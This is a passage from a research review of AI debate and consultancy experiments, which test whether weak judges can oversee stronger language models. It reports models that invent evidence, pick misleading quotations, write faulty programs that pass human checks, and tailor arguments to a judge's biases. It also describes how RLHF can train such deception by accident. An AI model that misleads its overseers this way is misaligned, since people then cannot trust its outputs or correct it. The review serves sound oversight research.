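The main study of this kind is *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, by Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024). Two copies of a model replace the human debaters and argue for three rounds. They write at the same time, so each has seen only the opponent's arguments from earlier rounds. A debater gets up to 150 words per argument and a consultant up to 300, which limits both formats to 900 words in total.

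Debaters put their quotations between markers, and a simple program labels each one verified if the same words appear in the story, ignoring punctuation and capital letters, and unverified if they don't. The judge is told to trust only verified quotations. Without this check, a dishonest debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer was true, and the judge could not tell. Khan and colleagues therefore limited their conclusions to settings where debaters can show the judge verified evidence.

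The researchers kept only the hard QuALITY questions that every careful reader had answered correctly, so the right answers are unusually clear, even for QuALITY.

### Making a debater more persuasive

Khan and colleagues made 20 debaters of different strengths from four language models, mainly by best-of-N sampling. With N = 16, the model writes 16 versions of its argument. A second model, which like the judge has not seen the story, reads each version next to a placeholder that only asserts the opponent's answer. This second model estimates the probability that it would choose the debater's answer, and the debater uses the version with the highest estimate. Some debaters also used critique and refinement, in which a critic that has read the story suggests improvements, a scorer picks the most helpful suggestion, and the debater rewrites its argument. This raised win rates less than best-of-N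 did, and neither method requires anyone to know the right answer.

The 20 debaters then met in a tournament with GPT-4-Turbo, at the time OpenAI's strongest model, as the judge. Each pair argued both sides of every question, since some answers are easier to defend than others. From the results the researchers computed Elo ratings, a system used in chess, in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often each player will win:

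expected win rate of player 1 = 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

A lead of 100 points, for example, corresponds to winning 64% of the time. In the study, "persuasive" means only that a debater wins often, whichever answer it has to defend.

Each debater also received separate ratings for defending the right answer and the wrong answer. Models did better when defending the right answer, and the gap was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings. In a debate between two copies of the same model, this gap determines how often the judge is right. If a model's rating is 200 points higher when it defends the right answer, the copy defending that answer should win 76% of the time.

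When Khan and colleagues ran such debates on new questions, the judge was more accurate with higher-rated debaters. The trend also appeared when Claude 2.1 or GPT-3.5-Turbo judged. It was less clear when one model selected the arguments and another judged them, probably because the two found different arguments convincing. A debater's rating depended more on its underlying language model than on how many arguments it could choose from. The trend is therefore partly a comparison between weaker and stronger models, which differ in much more than persuasiveness. However, it also held when the researchers looked only at Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo debaters that chose from different numbers of arguments.

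Khan and colleagues called this trend weak evidence that debate would produce the truth under optimal play, which seems a fair assessment. Arnesen and colleagues, who later trained debaters on the same task, added that the trend's direction is ambiguous among the strongest debaters, those at GPT-4's level. The trend rises as debaters go from poor to competent, but it may flatten or reverse as they improve further.

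### Accuracy with model and human judges

The table shows judge accuracy with the most persuasive experts, GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16.

| What the judge had | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question and two answers only | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| The whole story | 92.5% | at least 89% (estimate) |

In the first column, the judge and debaters are the same model and differ only in that the debaters have read the story. Debate closed about 60% of the gap between a judge with no help and a judge with the full text. Khan and colleagues did not test human judges with the full text. They took the 89% figure from QuALITY's own readers and expected the true figure to be higher, because they had removed the questions on which careful readers disagreed.

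The researchers selected 21 human judges from 30 people, based on how much they agreed with one another and how well they explained their verdicts. Selecting them for accuracy would have required the right answers, which the method is supposed to do without. Some judges read a finished debate, while others could comment after each round. Accuracy was the same in both cases. This surprised the researchers, because a judge who can ask questions can steer the debate towards whatever is still unclear.

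Human judges were somewhat underconfident after debates, whereas the people in Michael and colleagues' study were overconfident when they were most certain. When Khan and colleagues discarded verdicts given with less than 75% confidence, they kept 65% of the questions, and accuracy on those was 94%. Combining six judges' verdicts, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy on all questions to as much as 98%. GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident in every format.

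The evidence that debate beat consultancy here is strong. The final test had only 47 questions, but debate also did better in every preliminary experiment that compared the two. Those experiments used other questions and varied the models, the prompts and the length of the arguments.

The evidence that debaters' skill helps is weaker for human judges than for model judges. When people judged debates by two weaker debaters, one based on Claude 2.1 and one on GPT-3.5-Turbo, their accuracy was lower than in any of the experiments with GPT-4 models. But the questions were different, and the two weaker debaters gave very similar results even though their ratings were 139 points apart. The stronger of the two was only 62 points below GPT-4-Turbo. People and models evidently don't find the same things persuasive, so a rating based on model judges only roughly predicts how well a debater will do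 with people.

### Why better consultants made judges worse

Best-of-N had the opposite effect in consultancy, where more persuasive consultants made the model judge less accurate. Part of the reason is arithmetic. Suppose the honest consultants persuade the judge in a share h of cases and the dishonest ones, who make up half of the total, in a share d. Then

judge accuracy = (h + 1 − d) / 2

and the consultants' average success rate is w = (h + d) / 2. Putting the two together gives

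judge accuracy = h + ½ − w.

Selecting for persuasiveness raises w, the rate at which dishonest consultants convince the judge. Accuracy then falls unless h, the rate for honest consultants, rises by at least as much. If honest consultants already succeed nearly every time, h can't rise much.

In the experiment, selection helped dishonest consultants more than honest ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that RLHF had already made the models good at defending right answers and poor at defending wrong ones, so dishonest consultants had more room to improve.

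In a debate, the judge can't agree with both sides. When both copies of the model become more skilled, accuracy rises only if the honest copy benefits more than the dishonest one. This isn't mathematically guaranteed, so the rise in accuracy under debate is more informative than the fall under consultancy.

The human judges' mistakes suggest why the honest debater benefits from greater skill, and they follow the pattern that Michael and colleagues had found. In 74% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, and more skilled consultants would make this problem worse. In 67% of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the honest debater had chosen its quotations badly, which more skill can fix.

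Accuracy in consultancy also fell partly because the judge was gullible. Arnesen and colleagues noted that GPT-4-Turbo agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. Under the formula above, such a judge can be right at most 60% of the time, even if honest consultants always persuade it. The score of 54% therefore reflects the judge's tendency to agree at least as much as the lack of an opponent. Human judges were harder to persuade of wrong answers and reached 78% in consultancy, so debate's ten-point lead among them is a fairer estimate of its advantage than its 22-point lead among model judges.

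### Quotations without arguments

If an opponent helps mainly by supplying missing passages, the arguments around them may not matter much. Khan and colleagues tested this with GPT-4-Turbo as both expert and judge, in versions where the debaters could only argue, only quote, or do both. The judge was least accurate with arguments alone, since dishonest debaters could lie more easily. It was most accurate with quotations alone, because adding arguments helped the dishonest side more than the honest side.

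In 2022, Parrish and colleagues had found a small difference in the same direction with human judges. The researchers kept the arguments in their main experiments because people find them more natural to read and they are closer to how people would use such a system. But 81% of the human judges who answered a survey said they mostly relied on quotations.

Longer debates didn't help either. Model judges did best after one or two rounds, and GPT-3.5-Turbo became clearly less accurate after the second. Debaters cannot see each other's arguments in the first round, so if refutation helped judges much, accuracy should have risen in the second and third. Accuracy in consultancy did improve with more rounds, perhaps because further questions made the judge less inclined to agree with the consultant.

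Skill in these debates seems to be largely skill at quoting. Debaters with higher ratings used more and longer verified quotations, while weaker debaters more often made quotations up. This fits the design, because the text is the only thing the judge lacks. In Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, Irving asked of debate experiments in general, "What is the dimension along which the debaters know more?" He said that in these experiments it is knowledge, and that for other tasks it may be something else. The rise in accuracy is good evidence that more capable debaters find better passages, but much weaker evidence that they would be better at exposing a false step in an argument the judge can already see.

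### From selecting arguments to training debaters

The 2018 proposal is about training, but Khan and colleagues trained none of their main debaters. Choosing the best of 16 arguments can only find the kinds of argument that the model already writes about one time in 16. It will almost never find a trick that the model would use once in a million attempts, whereas training can make such a trick common. Some readers of the study had expected "more persuasive" to mean models optimised directly against the judge, and thought that without this the result was weaker evidence about future systems.

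Members of the team replied that best-of-N with a scorer that imitates the judge is a reasonable approximation of a moderate amount of reinforcement learning. They agreed that actual training would apply far more optimization pressure and produce a wider range of skill. The reply is fair within those limits. In the study, going from 16 to 32 samples did not raise GPT-4-Turbo's rating any further, so the method had probably reached its limit well before unusual strategies would appear.

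An earlier attempt at training gave a less encouraging result. Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, trained versions of Claude 2 to debate by self-play, again with hidden QuALITY stories and checked quotations. In previous attempts at Anthropic, models had ignored their opponents and lost track of the debate over several rounds, so each debater now wrote a single opening statement and never saw the other side's. The reward was the judge's raw score for the debater's own answer minus its score for the other answer, so one side's gain was the other's loss. The judge was also a model, trained at the same time on the correct answers to 1,586 training questions.

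The judge's accuracy on 500 new questions rose during training. A "blind" judge, which had the same training but saw only the question and the two answers, did not improve.

| Training steps | Judge that reads the debate | Blind judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% |

The figures combine debates by stronger and weaker debaters, so the improvement comes from the judge getting better at reading debates. The debaters' ratings also rose, both with training and with best-of-N. But when Radhakrishnan compared debates by stronger and weaker debaters, he found no strong relation between their skill and the judge's accuracy. He suspected that the models were not yet capable enough. Accuracy also dropped considerably when one debater was much stronger than the other, so a skilled liar could beat a less skilled honest opponent.

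This project deliberately departed from the 2018 proposal. Anthropic and New York University planned for the judge to weigh the entire exchange, without requiring the debaters to narrow it down to one claim. They expected this to make debate less brittle, but also to mean that some questions would take a great deal of effort to settle and others might be impossible. The judge could also leave a debate undecided if neither side made a complete case, which they hoped would reduce the danger from obfuscated arguments. In the later studies on hidden stories, the judge also weighs whole transcripts, so none of them tests the step that the prime-counting game relies on, in which the debaters narrow their dispute to one claim.

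### A judge that does not simply agree

Arnesen and colleagues were the first to find that training models to win debates made the judge more accurate. Their debater was a version of Llama 3 with eight billion parameters, a small model even in 2024. They first trained it to imitate debates by people and by GPT-4, then trained it to win.

As a judge, an unmodified GPT-4-Turbo agreed with the researchers' consultants 72% of the time before the consultants were trained to persuade, although half of them were defending wrong answers. Its probabilities were also badly overconfident. The researchers fine-tuned it on human judges' verdicts from the two earlier studies, but never on debates by their own models. The fine-tuning made it more accurate and better calibrated.

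Arnesen and colleagues trained the debaters with a modified form of direct preference optimisation (DPO). Standard DPO trains a model on pairs of outputs, with one of each pair marked as better, so that it becomes more likely to produce the better one.

1. At each of its turns, the debater writes two different speeches for the same side.
2. The debate continues separately from each speech until it ends.
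3. The judge gives its confidence in the debater's answer at the end of every branch.
4. A speech's reward, r, is the average confidence over the branches that follow from it.

Standard DPO would record only which speech did better. The modified version also uses the size of the difference, by training the model towards preferring speech 0 to speech 1 with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(r₀ − r₁)))

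where the researchers set γ to 7 for debate. If one speech leaves the judge 20 percentage points more confident than the other, the target is an 80% preference. If the two speeches do equally well, the target is 50%, and the model has no reason to favour either.

Training raised the model's win rate against other versions of itself from 31% to 67%. Judge accuracy on 433 test questions rose by four percentage points, a difference that chance would produce less than once in a million times. Similar training also made consultants more persuasive, but it didn't change the judge's accuracy. Khan and colleagues had seen accuracy decline, and the most likely reason for the difference is that this judge was less gullible.

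The researchers also tried two stronger forms of consultancy, which use the same consultant but show the judge both sides. The table gives average accuracy over all stages of training.

| Format | What the judge sees | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One side's case | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | Each side's case separately, with the two verdicts averaged | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Both cases together, each written without sight of the other | 75% |
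| Debate | Both cases together, with second speeches that can answer the opponent | 77% |

The judge was nine points more accurate with debate than with ordinary consultancy, and seven points of that lead remained when neither side could reply to the other. The other two points may not come from replies either. The consultants had learned to persuade a judge who hears one side, and the debaters to persuade a judge who hears both, so debate training may have produced better speeches. In a separate test, debates with one speech per side gave the same accuracy as debates with two. Arnesen and colleagues concluded that refutation did not yet seem to affect the judge's decisions, either because the debaters were bad at it or because the judge did not use it.

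This result weakens the study as support for the 2018 argument, which relies entirely on refutation. The study does support a more modest claim, that competition during training rewards better habits. By the end of training, the debaters' speeches contained 96% more quoted words than at the start. The consultants quoted about 70% less, though with so much variation that the change was barely significant, and 98% of what they quoted in their second speech repeated the first.

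The debaters' skills also worked on a different judge. Their win rates with an untrained GPT-4o judge correlated almost perfectly (0.98) with their win rates under the judge they had trained against. For consultants the correlation was only 0.51. The consultants seem to have partly learned the quirks of their training judge, while the debaters learned to show any judge more of the story. An unsupported assertion is probably less convincing next to an opponent's quotation than by itself.

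A four-point gain with a small model is a modest start. The researchers warned that stronger debaters might still confuse the judge, for example with obfuscated arguments.

### Training on approval without an opponent

Consultancy was meant as a worst case of RLHF. In a separate experiment, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied how RLHF itself affects persuasion. They trained a small model, Llama-2-7B, to answer QuALITY questions and justify its answers, and another to write programs. Neither model faced an opponent. The rewards came from automatic stand-ins for human approval. For QuALITY, one stand-in was trained on human verdicts collected by Khan and colleagues, and the other on people's general preferences between chatbots. For programming, a solution earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests.

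People then checked the outputs, with three minutes and access to the story for each answer and ten minutes for each program. They approved more of the models' outputs after training than before, although the models' accuracy had hardly changed.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong outputs approved, before training | Wrong outputs approved, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
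| QuALITY, verdicts on debates and consultancies | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general chat preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models invented more plausible evidence, picked misleading passages and stopped contradicting themselves within an argument. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the human checkers wrote. Wen and colleagues had not asked the models to deceive anyone, and presented this behaviour as something ordinary RLHF can produce by accident.

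There is good reason to doubt the word "ordinary". In ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Fluri, Chandna and Carroll found in the code that the reward model for QuALITY never saw the story. The model in training saw only the beginning. In some 86% to 88% of cases, that part did not contain enough information to answer the question, so the model could only learn to sound right. When they repeated one of the QuALITY runs with the full story for both models, a newer base model and reasoning before the answer, accuracy rose during training from 49% to 72%.

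The original team defended the missing text as a deliberate imitation of supervisors who don't have time to read everything. That is reasonable to study, but the result should then be described differently. Fluri and colleagues reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the checks by people, so the finding that those particular models misled people stands. But it provides little evidence about RLHF in which the reward depends on information that is actually available.

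The QuALITY runs resemble a consultancy with no quotation checker, in which even the consultant rarely knows the answer. Arnesen and colleagues' consultants could read the whole story and had their quotations checked, and training did not make them mislead the judge any more. The comparison is loose, since the models, judges and training methods all differ, but it suggests that verified evidence provides some of the protection that people tend to credit to the opposing debater.

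### Truth, or what the model believes

Honest debaters may also have done better because models trained to be honest are bad at lying, a possibility that the human study had already raised about GPT-4. Khan and colleagues found that debaters sometimes conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer, and changed the prompts to make this rarer. They advised other experimenters to choose prompts by win rate rather than judge accuracy, because a model that concedes whenever it is assigned the wrong answer will produce a judge accuracy of 100% without testing debate. They said it was unclear whether debate would work with deceptive models.

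Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, tried to separate what is true from what the debater believes by using 145 moral dilemmas and questions of opinion, which have no agreed right answer. They asked four models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, for their view on each question several times in different wordings, and kept only the questions on which every model was consistent. The models then debated both sides, with a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge. All four won more often when they defended the view they had given earlier.

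Carro and colleagues took this as support for the claim that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, but the support is weak. The judge picked the same side of a given question about 85% of the time, regardless of who was debating and which side they were on. The researchers concluded that the judge's prior views had played a large part, but they didn't measure those views. Language models tend to agree with one another on many moral questions, so a debater that argued for its own opinion was probably often arguing for the judge's opinion too. It would then win more often even if it argued no better.

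A second result fits that explanation. When another model, GPT-5-chat, compared individual arguments without knowing what their writer believed, it rated those that went against the writer's view as clearer and more relevant. If the models were bad at defending what they did not believe, GPT-5-chat should have rated those arguments lower. Carro and colleagues also suggested a different explanation, that lying takes more effort and so leads to more elaborate arguments, but they doubted whether this idea from human psychology applies to language models.

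When the models could choose a side, they also often switched from their own opinion if the researchers described a judge whose character conflicted with it, and argued for the side that such a judge would favour. They rarely switched when they were told nothing about the judge. A debater that is free to choose its answer, as in the 2018 game, may therefore choose one to suit the judge. Whether this strategy succeeds depends on how well an opponent can change the judge's mind, which is hard to do when the judge reaches the same verdict 85% of the time.

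## Weaker models judging stronger ones when nothing is hidden

In the 2018 argument, the judge can see the whole problem but cannot do all the work of solving it. A weak language model judging stronger ones on a problem they can all see is in a similar position. The debaters have to help by pointing out something the judge can already see, because they have no hidden text to share.

When nothing is hidden from the judge, direct answering is a harder baseline to beat, and suitable tasks are hard to find. Shah and colleagues describe a tension between tasks so simple that ordinary human feedback already works well and tasks so complex for current models that training with AI-assisted oversight fails to get started. A small model is also only a partial stand-in for a person judging a superhuman system, which will probably be more persuasive than the person as well as better at reasoning.

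### Nine tasks and four judges

Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, ran the first broad test of this kind. They drew 128 questions from each of nine datasets and reduced every question to one right and one wrong answer. In three datasets, the debaters had an article that the judge could not see. In the other six, everyone saw the same material. Those six datasets covered college-level knowledge (MMLU), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), artificial logic puzzles (PrOntoQA), graduate-level science (GPQA), school mathematics (GSM8K) and college-level questions with images (MMMU).

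Gemini Pro 1.5, then one of Google's strongest models, played all the debaters and consultants. Four models served as judges, from the small Gemma 7B up to Gemini Pro 1.5 itself. Debaters defended assigned answers over three rounds. For each argument, Gemini Pro 1.5 wrote four versions and picked the one it rated most persuasive.

Debate beat consultancy on every task, but consultancy is easier to beat than direct answering. The table compares debate with direct answering, in which the judge had neither the article nor any help.

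| Judge | Article hidden from the judge | Text questions with nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Debate no better | Debate worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Debate better | Debate better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Debate better | No significant difference (p = 0.10) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Debate better | Debate worse |

On the questions with images, which only Gemini Pro 1.5 could judge, the difference was not significant either.

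Kenton and colleagues thought that Gemma was probably too weak to learn anything from a debate, and that Gemini Pro 1.5 had nothing to gain from copies of itself. The two middle judges are therefore the best test of a capability gap, and they showed a small benefit or none. Even the one positive result is weak, because with four judges, the chance that at least one would reach p = 0.037 by luck is about 14% if the tests are independent. The Alignment Forum post *Inference only debate experiments using math problems* describes similar results from a small study that used GSM8K questions with 100 generated wrong answers.

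The link between persuasiveness and accuracy seen with hidden stories was also weaker when nothing was hidden from the judge. Kenton and colleagues compared five debaters of different strengths and found that stronger debaters made the judge more accurate on tasks with a hidden article. On tasks with nothing hidden, the debaters' ratings and the judge's accuracy varied much less. A judge who can see the whole problem probably depends less on what the debaters write.

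Several changes that should have helped did not. Three rounds of debate were no better than one, and choosing the best of four arguments was not significantly better than using the first. Kenton and colleagues called both findings mildly negative signs for debate as a training method. Asking the judge to reason before its verdict made no difference or lowered its accuracy, perhaps because a weak judge followed its own poor reasoning over better reasoning in the transcript.

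Developers train models to answer questions but hardly ever to judge debates, so judges are better prepared to answer directly. Kenton and colleagues therefore suspected that a little fine-tuning on debates might be enough for debate to win. The study can't rule that out, but it does show that an ordinary 2024 model gained little from watching two stronger models argue about a problem it could already see.

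### Letting the model choose its answer

A developer would not normally tell a model to defend a wrong answer. To approximate real use, Kenton and colleagues also scored open consultancy and open debate, in which the model chooses which answer to defend. They reused existing conversations for both. They asked the stronger model each question directly, then kept only the consultancies in which it had defended the same answer. For open debate, they treated the debater defending that answer as the one who had chosen, while its opponent defended the other answer.

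In open consultancy, the judge was about as likely to believe the consultant when it was wrong as when it was right. In open debate, the judge was much better at noticing a wrong choice but somewhat worse at accepting a right one. These effects roughly cancelled out on the tasks with nothing hidden, so overall judge accuracy was about the same, but judges were more accurate with open consultancy on the tasks with a hidden article.

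Debate and consultancy can lead to equally accurate verdicts but give the model very different incentives. Suppose, using invented numbers that follow the pattern, that a model is right 80% of the time. As a consultant, it convinces the judge 90% of the time whether it is right or wrong. In debate, it wins 80% of the time when right and 50% when wrong. The judge is right 74% of the time in both formats. But being right doesn't help the consultant convince the judge, while it raises the debater's chance of winning by 30 percentage points. If verdicts were used as rewards, only debate would push the model towards true answers.

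This is the study's most encouraging result for the 2018 proposal, which depends on what the reward trains models to do. An important limitation is that the "chosen" answers were the ones the model gave when nobody was judging it. A model that picked its answer to win might pick differently, and the filtered data can't show how often.

### A critic that may agree

The next attempts came from Palaestra Research, a small research group. In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported that debate did not meaningfully improve judge accuracy over consultancy on programming problems and visual puzzles. They tested GPT-5-mini debaters with a GPT-5-nano judge, and two small Qwen models in the same roles.

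*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, which they wrote with Naman Goyal in May 2026, uses a proposer–critic format and reports better results with mostly stronger models.

1. The proposer writes a solution to the problem.
2. The critic reads the solution and decides whether to agree or disagree with it, giving reasons.
3. Both make two further rounds of speeches, writing at the same time.
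4. The judge, who sees the problem and the whole exchange, decides whether the solution is correct.

The main baseline is open consultancy, which uses the same proposer and solution but has no critic. Any difference in results between the formats therefore comes from what the judge reads about the solution.

The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems from CodeContests+ and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. In an ARC puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. A program counts as correct if it passes hidden tests, and a puzzle answer if it matches the right grid exactly. The researchers dropped several benchmarks because their models already solved nearly everything, and others because too many of the official answers were wrong.

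They scored the judges by macro-F1. For each of the two verdicts, "correct" and "incorrect", they computed

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

For "correct", a hit is a right solution that the judge accepts, a false alarm is a wrong solution that it accepts, and a miss is a right solution that it rejects. For "incorrect", a hit is a wrong solution that the judge rejects, and the false alarms and misses swap. Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores, so a judge needs to both accept right solutions and reject wrong ones to do well. If a proposer is right 60.8% of the time, a judge that accepts everything has an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of 0.378, because it never rejects a wrong solution.

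The table gives debate's gain over open consultancy in hundredths of macro-F1, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Solved alone: debater | Solved alone: judge | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) |
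| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) |

The gains in the first three rows are large and very unlikely to be due to chance. In the last two rows, the experiment would probably have detected any gain of more than three to five points.

Gemini 3 Flash could solve only one puzzle in eight, but with a critic's help its verdicts on Gemini 3.1 Pro's solutions reached a macro-F1 of 0.906. An ARC puzzle is hard to solve, but a claim about one part of a solution is fairly easy to check. If the critic says that the proposer's rule gives the wrong colour in the second example, the judge only has to look at that example. The last step of the prime game is similar, because the judge only has to test a single number.

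The critic's effect depended on the judge's existing tendencies. In a version with no later speeches, adding the critic made the Qwen3.5-35B judge 35 percentage points less likely to accept a wrong program and hardly affected its treatment of right ones. Gemini 3 Flash also rejected many more wrong answers. Opus 4.5, by contrast, had been rejecting too many right answers, and the critic mainly led it to accept 33 percentage points more of them. Rejecting wrong answers matters more if the verdicts are used as rewards, because rewarding a wrong answer teaches a model to repeat it, while failing to reward a right one misses a chance to reinforce it.

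### What the critic has to add

The researchers proposed two requirements for debate to help. The critic must be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the solution, and the judge must check the critic's claims rather than summarise them as testimony.

For the first part, they compared the critic's own macro-F1 with the judge's score without any speeches. The critic scored clearly higher in the three pairings where debate helped, and the same or slightly lower in the other two. A more obvious measure, whether the stronger model is better at checking solutions than at producing them, did not predict the results. It was better at checking in every pairing, but that doesn't help a judge that can already check just as well.

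For the second part, they reviewed transcripts in which the judge had reached the right verdict and recorded whether it had worked anything out for itself. In the pairings where debate helped, judges had done so in 91% to 100% of full debates. The gpt-oss judge had done so in 82% of consultancies but only 31% of debates, and the smallest Qwen judge in 67% of consultancies and 53% of debates. So a critic's presence seems to have made these two judges less likely to work things out for themselves.

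With only five pairings, this is little more than a plausible hypothesis, as the researchers acknowledged. Three pairings met both parts of the condition and two met neither, so the data can't show whether both parts are necessary. The three pairings where debate helped were also the most capable, and two of them worked on puzzles, while both pairings where it failed worked on code.

A further test supports the first part. The researchers kept the Qwen3.5-122B debates and changed only the judge or its instructions. The original prompt instructed the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and to work through an example, while the simpler prompt left out such advice.

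| Judge and prompt | Consultancy | Debate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B, original | 0.692 | 0.833 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, simpler | 0.774 | 0.847 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, original | 0.805 | 0.837 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, simpler | 0.820 | 0.839 | 1.9 |

Debate's score hardly changes from row to row; the gain shrinks because consultancy improves. About half of the headline gain for this pairing therefore came from a prompt that lowered consultancy's score, and the researchers consider 7.3 the more reliable figure. In some of the debates they examined, the sceptical instructions led the judge to invent counterexamples, often with arithmetic mistakes, and to overrule two debaters who were both right. The researchers did not repeat the puzzle experiments with the simpler prompt, so it is unknown whether those gains would shrink too.

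The constant score suggests that the judge mostly adopts the critic's verdict. In the pairings where debate helped, judges who saw the critic ended up within three points of the critic's own macro-F1. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) added a more direct measure in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, an updated account from June. The Qwen3.5-35B judge's recall, roughly the share of cases it classified correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of that drop is expected, since critics make more mistakes on harder problems, but the researchers concluded that the judge was probably "just rubber stamping".

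This seems inconsistent with the second part of their condition. The judges work through an example before they agree, but this seldom seems to change the outcome. A judge who checked the critic's claims should catch some of the critic's mistakes and so do better than the critic alone. If the judge can't do better, the developer could skip the judge and use the critic's verdict directly. That would be fine with an honest critic, but debate is supposed to work even when nobody knows which of the agents is honest.

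Part of the problem may be that the critic and judge always came from the same family of models. A reader of the June account suggested testing judges from other families, and the researchers agreed that models from the same family may well miss the same errors.

### Rebuttals and the results in mathematics

Speeches after the critic's opening made almost no difference. In the pairings where debate helped, the judge reached the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases whether it read the full debate or only the solution and the critic's opening. The earlier studies with hidden stories had also found little benefit from extra rounds, probably because debate helped those judges mainly by giving them quotations from the story. These tasks have no hidden text to quote, so the result is more surprising here. Rebuttals might still be useful in training.

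A second consultant did not help either. With two independent proposers, each defending its own solution, the Qwen3.5-35B judge gained a statistically insignificant 2.1 points and the smallest judge lost 5.6. Two one-sided cases had worked much better in Arnesen and colleagues' experiment with hidden stories, but there the consultants defended opposing answers to the same question. A second consultant is plausibly most useful when it brings new evidence, and less useful when the judge needs someone to find a mistake.

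In June, Elasky and colleagues added three of the pairings and more than 700 difficult mathematics problems, many of them at olympiad level. The table gives macro-F1 with and without the later speeches.

| Debaters and judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Solution and critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
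| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

The judge did better with debate than with consultancy in the first two pairings, bringing the total to five successes out of eight. Compared with reading the solution alone (the first column), debate helped only the larger Qwen pair. In all three pairings, the judge did worse after reading the proposer's defence than after reading the solution alone, because the defence led it to accept wrong answers. The gpt-oss pair's gain over consultancy seems to come from avoiding the harm caused by the consultant's speeches.

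On code and puzzles, the three successful pairings also beat the solution-only baseline, by 15 to 19 points in full debates. That makes four clear successes out of eight. This count is the more useful one because a developer can choose not to ask the proposer for a defence. It still compares well with the 2024 results, when direct answering was the baseline that debate failed to beat. However, the two baselines differ, because Kenton and colleagues' judge picked one of two given answers, while this judge assesses a full solution from a stronger model.

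### Whether this counts as debate

The June account drew two objections from a commenter called Julian, evidently Julian Michael, who had led the 2023 study with human debaters. One was that the scoring measure, macro-F1, could make debate look better even if both judges were guessing. Macro-F1 favours judges whose verdicts are more evenly balanced, and a consultancy judge accepts more often than a debate judge.

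Elasky and colleagues answered this well. With Qwen3.5-35B on code, the judge accepted 79.0% of solutions in debate and 86.4% in consultancy. Judges who accepted solutions at random at those rates would score 0.498 and 0.487, a difference of about one point. The measured difference was 14 points. They also computed Youden's J, the share of right solutions accepted minus the share of wrong solutions accepted, which is zero for any judge that guesses. Debate was significantly better by that measure in all five successful pairings. Plain accuracy rose too, by 7.6 points for Qwen on code and about 11 for each of the two puzzle pairings, but only 2.5 for Qwen on mathematics.

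The other objection was that letting the critic agree makes the protocol "a scaffolded grader" rather than adversarial debate. Michael thinks the adversarial setting is the one that needs testing for scalable oversight. Elasky and colleagues accepted the description. Kenton had suggested letting the critic choose its side, and they did so to make the comparison with open consultancy as fair as possible. They hope to train models on both this version and a zero-sum one. Their proposed reward scheme rewards the winner and penalizes the loser when the two disagree. When they agree, neither is rewarded, and both are penalized if they are wrong.

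The objection is right about the experiment, but the main difference from the 2018 game is that nobody had rewarded these critics for persuading a judge. The critics were free to agree, but the agents in the 2018 game may also give the same answer. These critics were ordinary models asked to assess a solution, and they did so fairly honestly. Most of their errors on the puzzles came from accepting wrong answers, not from making up faults. A model trained to win might learn to invent faults, and a judge that tends to adopt the critic's verdict would have trouble noticing.

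The study is therefore good evidence that an honest and more capable critic can help a weak judge when the judge can see the whole problem. Debate could hardly work if that were false. But testing the central claim of the 2018 proposal, that lies lose to refutations, requires a critic or proposer with a reason to lie.

### How the judge fares as the gap widens

According to Elasky and colleagues' condition, debate helps most when the critic is far better than the judge. But the judge doesn't necessarily become more reliable as the gap grows, because a judge that starts with low accuracy can improve a lot and still give many wrong verdicts. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how the overall chance of success changes with the gap.

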